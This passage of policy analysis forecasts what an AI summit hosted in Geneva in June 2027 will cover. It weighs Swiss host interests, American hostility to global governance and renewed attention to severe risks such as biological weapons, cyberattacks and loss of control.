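The explanations for the earlier shift lead to different predictions for June 2027. Switzerland's interest in attracting investment and appearing trustworthy would lead to a text on innovation and safe use, as its chosen theme suggests. American hostility to global governance would lead to few obligations and careful wording about international bodies. If doubts about catastrophe kept severe risks off the agenda, those risks should now return, because the past year has given governments more reason to take them seriously.

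The hosts' interests have been the best guide to the summits' agendas so far, so Geneva will probably bring back the word "safe" without reviving the plan for severe-risk thresholds. Swiss members of parliament who want more ambition could change that, as could British negotiators seeking support for the Manchester Compact. A good test will be whether the first Swiss draft names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.
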